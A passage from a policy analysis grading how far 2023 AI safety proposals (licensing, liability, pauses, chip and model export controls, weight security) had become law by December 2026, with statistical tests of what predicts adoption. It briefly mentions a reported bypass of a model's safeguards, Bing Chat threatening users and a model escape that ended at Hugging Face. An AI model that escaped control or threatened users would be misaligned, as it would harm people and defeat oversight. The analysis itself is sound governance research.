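The legal authority for all this is weak. The export-control statute carries penalties, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls its application to a model, and to remote use of one, novel. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), judging the authority "plausible" but the facts "murky". The government seems to have used no legal power in OpenAI's case. It made a request two weeks after OpenAI had seen what happened to a rival that displeased the government. S&P Global reported that Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Trump, however, wrote in September that "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over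 these companies", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

What the administration still controlled by the end of the year is harder to establish. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, outsiders still didn't know, among other things, which models it covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the companies, and the vice president praised working with the industry instead of regulating it, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). When Anthropic released its next two models in November, organisations that wanted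 the less restricted one could apply through the company's own verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This was looser than the customer-by-customer approval in June, though officials may have seen the models first.

Some observers think the whole practice amounts to licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, because a company that declines has to expect punishment. Conner wrote both that article and the October one, so they represent one person's view. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also says that a pending licensing bill, the MONITOR Act, would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The government has indeed delayed releases and chosen users, but a licence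 normally also comes with known criteria, a formal decision and a way to appeal, and none of those is visible here. The public evidence of approvals comes almost entirely from a few weeks in June and July.

Little of this seems to come from the 2023 proposals, in which Altman, Blumenthal and Hawley wanted a new regulator with broad safety standards. The June order gives the central decision to an intelligence agency, covers only cyber abilities, and mentions licensing only to disclaim it. Anthropic's Mythos was the immediate trigger, and officials used a tool from export law. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the two June measures as part of a shift that moves the question of access from open politics to national security. AI safety researchers probably helped indirectly, because their years of arguing for government testing had given the administration an institute that could examine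 a model before release, but the approval itself most likely arose separately.

Licensing is graded "none" for force in American law. Release approval is much harder to grade. "Voluntary" fits best, because a company that released a covered model without consent would break no published rule, but the word understates the pressure. A lenient reader would call release approval "binding and applied", since OpenAI changed its launch and Anthropic switched its models off, while a strict reader would say that nothing has been adopted because no rule exists. Its fidelity to the 2023 proposals is low, and its durability can't be graded properly while the framework is secret. A future president could drop the practice without a vote, or without telling anyone.

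### Liability

Liability makes a developer pay after something goes wrong. The approach is appealing because it gives the developer a reason to find out which safety measures work, so officials don't have to know.

Ordinary negligence law already applies to AI developers, but it is poorly suited to catastrophic risks. A victim has to show that the company was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm, which is difficult when nobody can fully explain why a model acted as it did. A company also can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed strict liability, which removes the need to prove carelessness, and punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

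Suppose a way of deploying a model carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is

10^−4 × $10^13 = $1 billion,

but no court could ever collect $10 trillion. If the same deployment also has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a limited accident of a similar kind, a court could charge $100 billion when that accident happens. The company would then face an expected cost of $1 billion, equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe. Few companies could pay $100 billion either, so Weil also wanted compulsory insurance. The obvious weakness is that a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never occurred.

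No legislature has gone that far. SB 1047, a more modest bill from 2024, would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers. It listed factors for judging whether a developer had met that duty, such as the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol and how the protocol compared with those of rivals. It also would have voided contract terms that shifted liability onto customers. Only the attorney general could have sued for penalties under the bill, but victims bringing ordinary negligence claims would have had a much clearer standard to cite.

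Senator Wiener's later bill, SB 53, dropped the duty of care. The framework that a company publishes under SB 53 may still help a victim a little, because a lawyer can show a jury what the company promised and what it did. New York's RAISE Act likewise leaves enforcement to the state and gives victims no new right to sue.

The European Commission had started earlier, proposing an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 that would have helped victims prove fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's breach of duty had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

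The EU did adopt a stricter measure in 2024, the revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. A maker can be liable for a defect without having been careless, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write this into national law. The Commission proposed the change as an update to consumer law from 1985, seven months before the Future of Life Institute asked for strict liability in April 2023, so the institute's request did not prompt the proposal. The directive covers harm to individuals, not losses to businesses or society at large.

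Members of Congress have proposed AI liability rules for years. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework would have let private individuals sue AI companies. In 2025, Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under federal law. The SAFE AI Act, one of the pending drafts, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. That clause would cover an escape like the one that ended at Hugging Face, and the victim would not have to prove the developer was careless.

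No new liability for frontier developers is therefore in force in the United States. The EU's product rules are "binding but not yet applied" as of early December. They partly match the institute's proposal, but there is little sign that they derive from it. Here too, a grade based on statutes misses changes made by judges, who can extend old law to new products. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead after her son's suicide. If higher courts agree, developers could face much of the liability that the bills would impose, without any legislature adopting it.

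### General halts, conditional halts and fixed delays

People use the word "pause" for at least three different measures. A general halt stops all developers' work regardless of test results. A conditional halt stops one developer or one model when something goes wrong. A fixed delay makes developers wait a set time between steps.

| Kind | Proposal | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| General halt | Open letter, March 2023 | Training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months |
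| General halt | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence, its "precursors" and, for a time, advanced AI development |
| Conditional halt | Lieu–Moran kill-switch bill | A model that the Department of Homeland Security orders shut down |
| Conditional halt | Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Training that the government judges too risky |
| Fixed delay | Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Use of a much stronger model to build the next one, for perhaps 60 to 90 days |

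In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause immediately and governments to impose a moratorium if they didn't. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no major laboratory announced a pause. Altman said that April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but the company was following its own schedule, and it kept working on GPT-4 and its successors.

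The letter's critics argued that a halt would disadvantage those who obeyed it and that nobody could check whether China had stopped. They also pointed out that chips would keep improving during the pause, so progress might jump afterward. The first two objections still dominate. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said, "We cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI", arguing that America would lose its edge to China. Roll Call also quotes him as saying that companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to.

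More recent proposals try to answer these objections. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted governments to have a workable way to slow down together, which the 2023 letter lacked, without asking anyone to stop yet. Because the signatories worked at the companies that would have to slow down, opponents could hardly dismiss them as outsiders who didn't understand the technology.

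Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause. His plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, a government power to block risky training, and a fixed delay. Under the delay, a company with a much stronger model would have to wait before using it to help build its successor, so that people had time to study it.

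A wait of two to three months would slow progress more when AI was advancing faster. If a company needed six months to go from one model to the next, the wait would stretch that to eight or nine months and slow progress by 25% to 33%. If automated research had cut the cycle to two months, the wait would stretch it to four or five and slow progress by 50% to 60%. These figures assume that the company gets nothing useful done during the wait. In practice it could keep working with its older models, so the slowdown would be smaller. The delay would have this larger effect on faster research without anyone having to agree on a test, but it would end whether or not the researchers had understood the model.

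A delay before internal use is very different from the 30 days of access in Trump's June order, which come before a model goes to other partners. OpenAI could have kept using GPT-5.6 to build its successor during the 13 days the public waited.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). This was the standard objection to Altman's licensing proposal three years earlier. Large companies can afford audits and evaluators more easily than small ones can, so the objection applies more strongly to those parts of the plan than to the delay, which would burden the leading developers most.

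The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, went much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill resembles a public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover existing systems. Any ban that starts before superintelligence exists has this problem, because it has to define the danger by earlier signs, and current models may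 already show some of them. By November, Casar was describing a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

Conditional halts have been adopted more often than general ones, but mostly as promises. The Seoul commitments and the EU's Code include them, while Anthropic dropped its own in February 2026. The bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would make such halts enforceable by requiring powerful models to have a kill switch and letting Homeland Security order a shutdown. California's SB 1047 also included a kill switch requirement, which the state later abandoned, but it did not give the government the power to order a shutdown.

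General halts and fixed delays both get "none" for force, so their fidelity and durability can't be graded. Conditional halts are graded "voluntary" for force. Their fidelity is partial because the company decides whether the condition applies, and their durability is poor after Anthropic's retreat. The events of June 2026 complicate this last grade, because Anthropic's models went offline due to a government order about three months before Lieu was urging support for a bill that would let officials order a shutdown.

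## Controls on chips, cloud customers and model exports

The order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 used export-control law, which lets US officials restrict what companies send abroad and to whom. Four of Muehlhauser's twelve 2023 ideas overlap with this kind of national security work: export controls on frontier models, security features in chips, tracking of chips and large clusters, and strong protection for model weights. The US government has taken up or considered parts of all four, mostly with China in mind.

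### The chip controls of October 2022

In October 2022, six months before Muehlhauser published his list, the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since expanded the controls to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power needed for frontier AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

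Much of the groundwork came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which started in 2019 with funding from Open Philanthropy. In 2020, CSET researchers Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn argued that democracies should jointly restrict exports of the equipment for making advanced chips, so that China would have to keep buying the chips from them. The 2022 controls went further, restricting the chips as well as the equipment.

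Several people from CSET had moved to the White House by then. Khan and Tarun Chhabra worked on technology at the National Security Council, and Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held a senior post until mid-2022. Ben Buchanan, who helped put the controls in place, had also been at CSET. This is good evidence that CSET had influence, and its work probably helps explain why the 2022 controls were aimed at computing power for AI. The method was older, though, since the first Trump administration had used it in 2020 to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from many chips made with American technology.

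Competition with China was the main motive for the controls, and AI safety was at most a secondary motive for some of the people involved. Some of them did worry about AI safety or related risks, and Matheny had published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction. But the reasons officials gave in 2022 were China's military, weapons programmes and human rights abuses. A few weeks before the controls came out, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The controls fit this aim much better than they fit safety, because they would hold back Chinese developers regardless of how careful they are and do nothing about careless American ones.

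AI safety researchers disagree about whether the controls lower the risk. Marsh reports in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the research group AI Futures, that opinions within the group vary. A bigger American lead could give developers time to work on safety without falling behind. But it could also make the United States less interested in a deal with China to slow down, and Marsh considers such a deal much better than a race.

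The controls remained in place after a change of president but were loosened. In January 2026, BIS began deciding licences for some advanced chips bound for China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). One condition, published in the Federal Register, limits a company's shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what it ships to customers in the United States.

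### Customer checks by cloud providers

A company that can't buy chips can often rent them from a cloud provider. Banks have long had to find out who their customers are, and AI safety researchers wanted similar checks on anyone renting enough computing power to train a frontier model. In a brief of April 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked for a risk assessment before anyone got that much computing power. In October 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a full "know your customer" scheme, which they thought would show the government who was training powerful models and close a gap in the chip controls.

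Biden's executive order, issued the same month, directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce proposed the rule in January 2024, along with a requirement to verify foreign customers' identities, but never issued a final version.

The two halves of that rule have different origins. The identity checks go back to an order that Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers. The requirement to report training runs was not in that order, and very probably came from the AI safety field and its contacts in government. Neither half covered American customers, though they could just as well train a dangerous model.

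Customer checks came back in 2026 as part of the chip controls. The January rule requires Chinese buyers to screen their own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. A broader rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said this rule was meant to stop companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

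Under the November rule, an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold works out at

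12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

760 chips, each performing about 10^15 operations a second, would need just over four years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold at which American frontier-model laws apply. The rule therefore covers customers with far too little computing power to train a frontier model from scratch in a reasonable time.

The rule now requires data centre operators to check who owns their large customers, but not what those customers are training. It could therefore apply to a Chinese-owned firm that translates documents, but not to an American start-up training a dangerous model. Operators that already serve customers covered by the rule have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", as Morrison Foerster quotes the rule. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the threshold could still change.

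### Location checks on chips

Muehlhauser had several uses in mind for security features on chips, but Congress has focused on one of them, finding out whether exported chips have ended up in China.

One way to check is to send the chip a signal and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away:

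200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

The chip also needs a secret key that proves its identity, since otherwise a smuggler could leave another machine behind to respond in its place. The method can show that a chip sold to Malaysia is no longer near Malaysia, but it can't give an exact address.

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require checks on advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose them. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the text lets Commerce choose among several methods, including signals and "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who supports tighter checks and has no legal background, worries mainly that owners who know when an inspector is coming can move the evidence. The choice also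 matters for adoption, because if Commerce chose audits alone, nobody would have to add a security feature to a chip.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill that March, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, said that representatives of Nvidia, the industry's largest AI chip designer, had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster said that the representatives never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation.

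Supporters are now trying to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence act, which Congress almost always passes. According to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, the full House had approved its version of the defence act by mid-October 2026, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills being considered for the Senate's version. Negotiations were still going on in mid-November, and Rehman expected a final text in December.

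If it passes, the bill will track only exported chips, whereas Muehlhauser wanted the government to track advanced chips generally and require a licence to assemble large clusters of them. Biden's order made companies report large clusters until Trump revoked it, but the federal government has never required a licence for them. Marsh still says the government should create a registry of where AI chips are and who owns them. It would help the United States and China check that neither was hiding computing power, which they would need to do before either could trust an agreement to slow down.

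### From model weights to model access

A company can export a model by sending its weights abroad as a file. Muehlhauser's first idea was to control exports of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and he suggested setting the threshold at the amount $1 billion could buy.

The Biden administration adopted much of this in its last week. The AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, mainly set up a worldwide licensing system for chips. It also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose weights are kept private. The threshold was 10^26 operations. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule exempted open models and any closed model weaker than the best open ones. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export weights to most destinations without a licence, though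 the rule set strict security conditions for storing the most advanced weights abroad.

The exemption for open models left a large gap, because a developer could avoid the control by publishing a model's weights, making them available to everyone the rule was supposed to exclude. The practical argument for the exemption is that controlling one model's weights does little good when anyone can download an equally powerful model.

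On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditing agency, found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce should have submitted its announcement to Congress as a rule. BIS repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, including the control on weights, which had been in effect for 22 months without being enforced.

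By then, the government had briefly imposed a much tougher control on a single company. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The requirement also covered the company's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone.

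The Diffusion Rule had covered model weights, but the June letter covered the use of a model over the internet. Mayer Brown points out that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A bill then pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS had none. The November chip rule avoids this problem by controlling the chips in a data centre instead of the customer's connection to them.

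The letter gave no details of the danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials believed someone had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The company said the technique had turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in statute, so it objected more to the procedure than to the power itself.

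Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew the remaining controls a few days later. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and deal with security risks proactively. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as saying a licence was "no longer required" for either model.

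Muehlhauser had also suggested restricting online access to frontier models, but his aim was to prevent copying, while the June letter followed a report about hacking, so his proposal probably did not influence the letter. The think tank R Street objected that the directive had no published criteria. This also makes it hard to count the directive as adoption, because Commerce decided about one company and other developers could not tell from that decision what the rule was.

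### Security for model weights

Muehlhauser's fifth idea is strong information security for frontier models. Most of the security duties now in force came from AI laws, namely the EU AI Act and the framework duty in California's SB 53. The main attempt through export law was the Diffusion Rule's security conditions, which BIS never enforced. Yet information security seems the most natural of the four ideas for national security officials to adopt, because a spy who steals a model's weights doesn't need the chips to train it.

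None of these laws requires protection against the most capable state attackers. Marsh thinks data centres built to withstand such attackers would greatly reduce the risk of theft, but lists the idea among the policies AI Futures is unsure about.

### Adoption for another purpose

Someone who cares only about what the law requires would count a measure as adopted whatever the legislators' reasons, because a location check works the same way whether Congress wants to stop smuggling or prepare for a treaty. Others would say that the chip controls are a trade weapon and that AI safety researchers can't take credit for them.

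It makes sense to grade a rule's force without considering its purpose, because companies have to obey it either way. Purpose matters more for fidelity, since it usually determines who has to comply. Officials worried about China wrote rules about Chinese customers and exported chips, and imposed few requirements on American developers.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Force | Fidelity | Durability |
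|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | In force since 2022, looser for some chips | Binding and applied | High, to CSET's proposals | Good |
| Reports on cloud customers' training runs | Proposed in 2024, never finished | None | Partial, as drafted | Not gradable |
| Checks on Chinese cloud customers | In force since November 2026 | Binding and applied | Low | Too early to tell |
| Location checks on chips | Under negotiation | None | Partial, as drafted | Not gradable |
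| Licences for large clusters | No federal rule | None | Not gradable | Not gradable |
| Export control on weights | Repealed in November 2026 | None; earlier binding but never enforced | Partial | Nil |
| Directive on two Anthropic models | Withdrawn within three weeks | None; earlier binding and applied | Low | Nil |
| Security for weights | In force in the EU and California | Binding and applied | Partial | Good |

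A control's purpose also affects how long it lasts. A government can trade away a control that it values for its effect on a rival, but it would have less reason to do so if the control were meant to prevent a catastrophe. In 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies, then suspended the change in less than two months because of trade talks with China, according to Miller & Chevalier.

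## Comparing adopted and rejected proposals

An official who wants to stop chip smuggling has a reason to adopt location checks, but no particular reason to adopt incident reporting. Usefulness for national security may therefore predict adoption, as may low cost, existing company practice and several other factors. Testing any of these requires examining all twelve ideas that Muehlhauser published in April 2023, including those that were not adopted.

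### The tally

The list was for US policy, so the grades in the table cover only federal and state measures as they stood in early December 2026. Ideas 3, 4 and 6 each combine a milder measure with a stricter one, so each has two rows.

| Idea | Force | Fidelity | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Export controls on frontier models | None; earlier binding | Partial | Nil |
| 2. Security features on chips | None | Partial, as drafted | Not gradable |
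| 3a. Tracking of chips and clusters | None; earlier binding | Partial | Nil |
| 3b. Licences for large clusters | None | Not gradable | Not gradable |
| 4a. Tracking of frontier models | None; earlier binding | Partial | Nil |
| 4b. Licences for frontier models | None | Not gradable | Not gradable |
| 5. Information security | Binding and applied | Partial | Good |
| 6a. Safety testing | Binding and applied | Partial | Good |
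| 6b. Independent auditor | Binding but not yet applied | Partial | Too early to tell |
| 7. Money for selected safety research | Voluntary | Partial | Too early to tell |
| 8. Money for defensive security research | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |
| 9. Antitrust safe harbour | None | High, as drafted | Not gradable |
| 10. Incident reporting | Binding and applied | Partial | Good |
| 11. Clearer liability | None | Not gradable | Not gradable |
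| 12. Rapid shutdown | None | High, as drafted | Not gradable |

The two funding ideas fit this scale badly, because a research budget doesn't bind anyone. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for investment in interpretability, control and robustness, which is close to idea 7. Muehlhauser had warned that money for loosely defined topics could widen the gap between what AI can do and what people can check, so it helps that the plan names its topics. But CSIS found few details about how the administration would do this. Idea 8 has no grade because the federal government was funding computer security research long before 2023, and only new money for this purpose would count as adoption.

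Under a lenient rule, an idea counts as adopted if any American institution took up part of it after April 2023, even if the institution later dropped it. Seven of the eleven graded ideas pass (1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 10). Under a strict rule, part of the idea must have been binding law in December 2026, whether or not the duties had begun. Only information security, testing and incident reporting pass. No idea would pass a rule that required adoption of the whole idea.

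The three surviving proposals also lack the government tracking and licensing of frontier model development that were supposed to support them. Muehlhauser thought security requirements would be hard to implement without these measures. California adopted a security duty without either, so the state largely relies on developers to recognise that the law covers them.

The strict count understates the AI safety field's record in one respect, because the list was fixed in April 2023 and excludes proposals that advocates took up later. California law requires safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers, for example, but neither proposal was among the twelve ideas.

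### What political scientists would have expected

In the 1980s, the political scientist John Kingdon asked why some ideas reach a government's agenda while others disappear. He described specialists circulating ideas in a "primeval soup" and gradually refining them. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, names technical feasibility, financial feasibility and acceptable values among the criteria for survival. Kingdon also thought that the public had to tolerate an idea and that politicians had to be open to it. An idea that meets these conditions still has to wait for a policy window, a short period when a pressing problem, a ready solution and political willingness coincide.

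Schiff applied this theory to 63 AI policy documents that the US government published between 2016 and 2020. The documents often mentioned ethics, but broad ethical statements seldom led to specific measures. Privacy did better than inequality, and Schiff's preliminary explanation was that officials thought engineers could fix privacy problems without threatening the government's economic goals. Someone using this explanation in 2023 could reasonably have predicted that officials would be more likely to adopt a test engineers already knew how to run than a licence requirement that might stop a product.

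*AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019) addressed a similar question from within the AI safety field. Perry and Uuk complained that researchers had mostly discussed which policies would be good and had said little about how governments make them. They borrowed a classification from the political scientist Theodore Lowi, who thought the type of policy determines the kind of political conflict it causes. Regulatory policies restrict what people do, while distributive policies pay for something that benefits a particular group. Perry and Uuk expected the public to take little interest in most regulation, and expected regulators, experts and businesses to contest it among themselves.

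That describes most of the twelve ideas, which would regulate a small industry with a lot at stake. The survival of CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, also fits, because it is distributive and would require no AI developer to change its behaviour. Muehlhauser had left a national research cloud off his list because he guessed it would speed up AI research and let more people train dangerously large models.

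Everett Rogers studied how new practices spread, from one farm or hospital to the next as well as between governments. Federalism in America's *Policy Diffusion* lists his five attributes of an innovation:

- relative advantage, or how much better it seems than what it would replace
- compatibility with existing practices and values
- complexity, or how hard it is to understand and use
- trialability, or whether people can try it on a small scale first
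- observability, or whether others can see the results

Rogers expected complexity to slow an innovation's spread and the other four attributes to help it. Makse and Volden (2011), in *The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations*, tested his scheme on 27 criminal-justice policies that US states could have adopted between 1973 and 2002. They found that relative advantage, compatibility and complexity all affected how likely states were to adopt a policy. The attributes also affected how much states learned from each other and whether adoption followed a geographical pattern.

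This is the best evidence that a policy's own features matter, but it comes from one field of law. Menon and Mallinson (2022), in *Policy Diffusion Speed*, used a much larger database to test a related claim, that complexity and salience (how much public attention an issue gets) together influence the speed of adoption. They confirmed that salience has a more negative effect on speed when a policy is more complex. But the size of the effect varied substantially among the sets of policies in the database, so a result about prisons and policing may not carry over to AI.

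Makse and Volden also had far more data. Their 27 policies and 50 states give up to 1,350 state-policy pairs, whereas three states have passed frontier AI laws.

### Coding the proposals

These theories suggest seven features that someone could have looked for in April 2023. A "yes" to each question below should favour adoption.

- Company practice: did at least one leading AI company already do it?
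- Low cost: would it mostly mean paperwork, cheap equipment or work that leading companies were already doing?
- Few firms: would it apply to only a handful of companies?
- Legal model: could existing American law have supplied most of the wording?
- No new agency: could an existing body run it?
- No stopping power: does it avoid creating a way to block a model or shut down its computers?
- Security use: would an official who cared only about foreign rivals and spies want it?

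Proposals that match company practice or follow an existing legal model are compatible in Rogers's sense. A measure that companies already practise has also been tried. Low cost is one of Kingdon's criteria. Not giving officials the power to block products fits his criteria more loosely, since many American politicians dislike granting that power.

The table leaves out the two funding ideas. A question mark means that a reasonable person might reverse the answer. The last column uses the strict rule.

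| Measure | Company practice | Low cost | Few firms | Legal model | No new agency | No stopping power | Security use | Law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on models | No | No | Yes | Yes? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chip security features | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No? | Yes | No |
| Tracking of chips and clusters | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
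| Licences for clusters | No | No | Yes | No | No? | No | No | No |
| Tracking of frontier models | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No? | No |
| Licences for frontier models | No | No | Yes | No? | No | No | No | No |
| Information security | Yes? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety testing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No? | Yes |
| Independent auditor | Yes? | No? | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
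| Antitrust safe harbour | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | No |
| Incident reporting | No | Yes | No? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clearer liability | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rapid shutdown | No | Yes? | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Some answers have good evidence from the time. Muehlhauser illustrated his testing idea with OpenAI's report on GPT-4, a model that outsiders had tested, and noted that most data centres, as far as he knew, had no emergency power switch. Companies did not routinely report incidents either. Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025).

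Other answers are harder to determine. Export law clearly existed in 2023, but applying it to AI models was new. Egan, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, described the June 2026 directive as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Information security is also difficult to judge, since every leading company protected its models somehow, but perhaps not in the "extra-stringent" way Muehlhauser wanted.

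More careful definitions would remove some, but not all, of these doubts. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) built a scoring system for AI policies and concluded that no such system can be neutral, because somebody has to choose what to measure and how to weight it. They propose making those choices visible so that others can dispute them.

### How often luck produces a pattern

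With so few proposals, a feature can seem to predict adoption by chance. To see how to estimate this risk, suppose that six of twelve proposals have some feature, and that governments adopt five of those six and one of the other six.

That looks like a strong pattern. To check it, assume that the feature makes no difference and that the six adoptions fell on the twelve proposals at random. There are 924 ways to choose six proposals out of twelve. In 36 of them, exactly five of the chosen proposals have the feature, and in one of them all six do. The chance of a result at least this lopsided is therefore

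(36 + 1) ÷ 924 ≈ 0.04.

This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and 0.04 is its one-sided p-value. Researchers often treat anything below 0.05 as worth taking seriously.

But nobody tries only one feature. If someone tries seven independent features, none of which matters, and each has a 4% chance of producing such a pattern, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.96^7 ≈ 0.25.

Even if adoption is pure luck, someone who reports only the best of the seven predictors will have one that looks impressive about a quarter of the time.

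Here are the real counts for the thirteen measures, four of which were law in December 2026.

| Feature | Law, with the feature | Law, without it | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company practice | 3 of 3 | 1 of 10 | 0.01 |
| No stopping power | 4 of 8 | 0 of 5 | 0.10 |
| Legal model | 3 of 6 | 1 of 7 | 0.22 |
| No new agency | 4 of 11 | 0 of 2 | 0.46 |
| Low cost | 2 of 6 | 2 of 7 | 0.66 |
| Few firms | 3 of 10 | 1 of 3 | 0.80 |
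| Security use | 1 of 5 | 3 of 8 | 0.90 |

Company practice was the best predictor of adoption by a wide margin. Even after accounting for the seven predictors tested, chance would produce a result this strong at most about 9% of the time. None of the five measures that included stopping powers became law. This fits the history of licensing and shutdown duties, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker.

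The result for company practice is also fragile. Changing information security from "yes" to "no" raises the p-value from 0.01 to 0.08. The p-value would rise to 0.07 if Congress passed versions of the chip security and antitrust ideas, which it was still considering late in the year. Under the lenient rule, which counts measures that a government later withdrew, the p-value is 0.12 for company practice and 0.09 for the absence of stopping power, which reverses their order.

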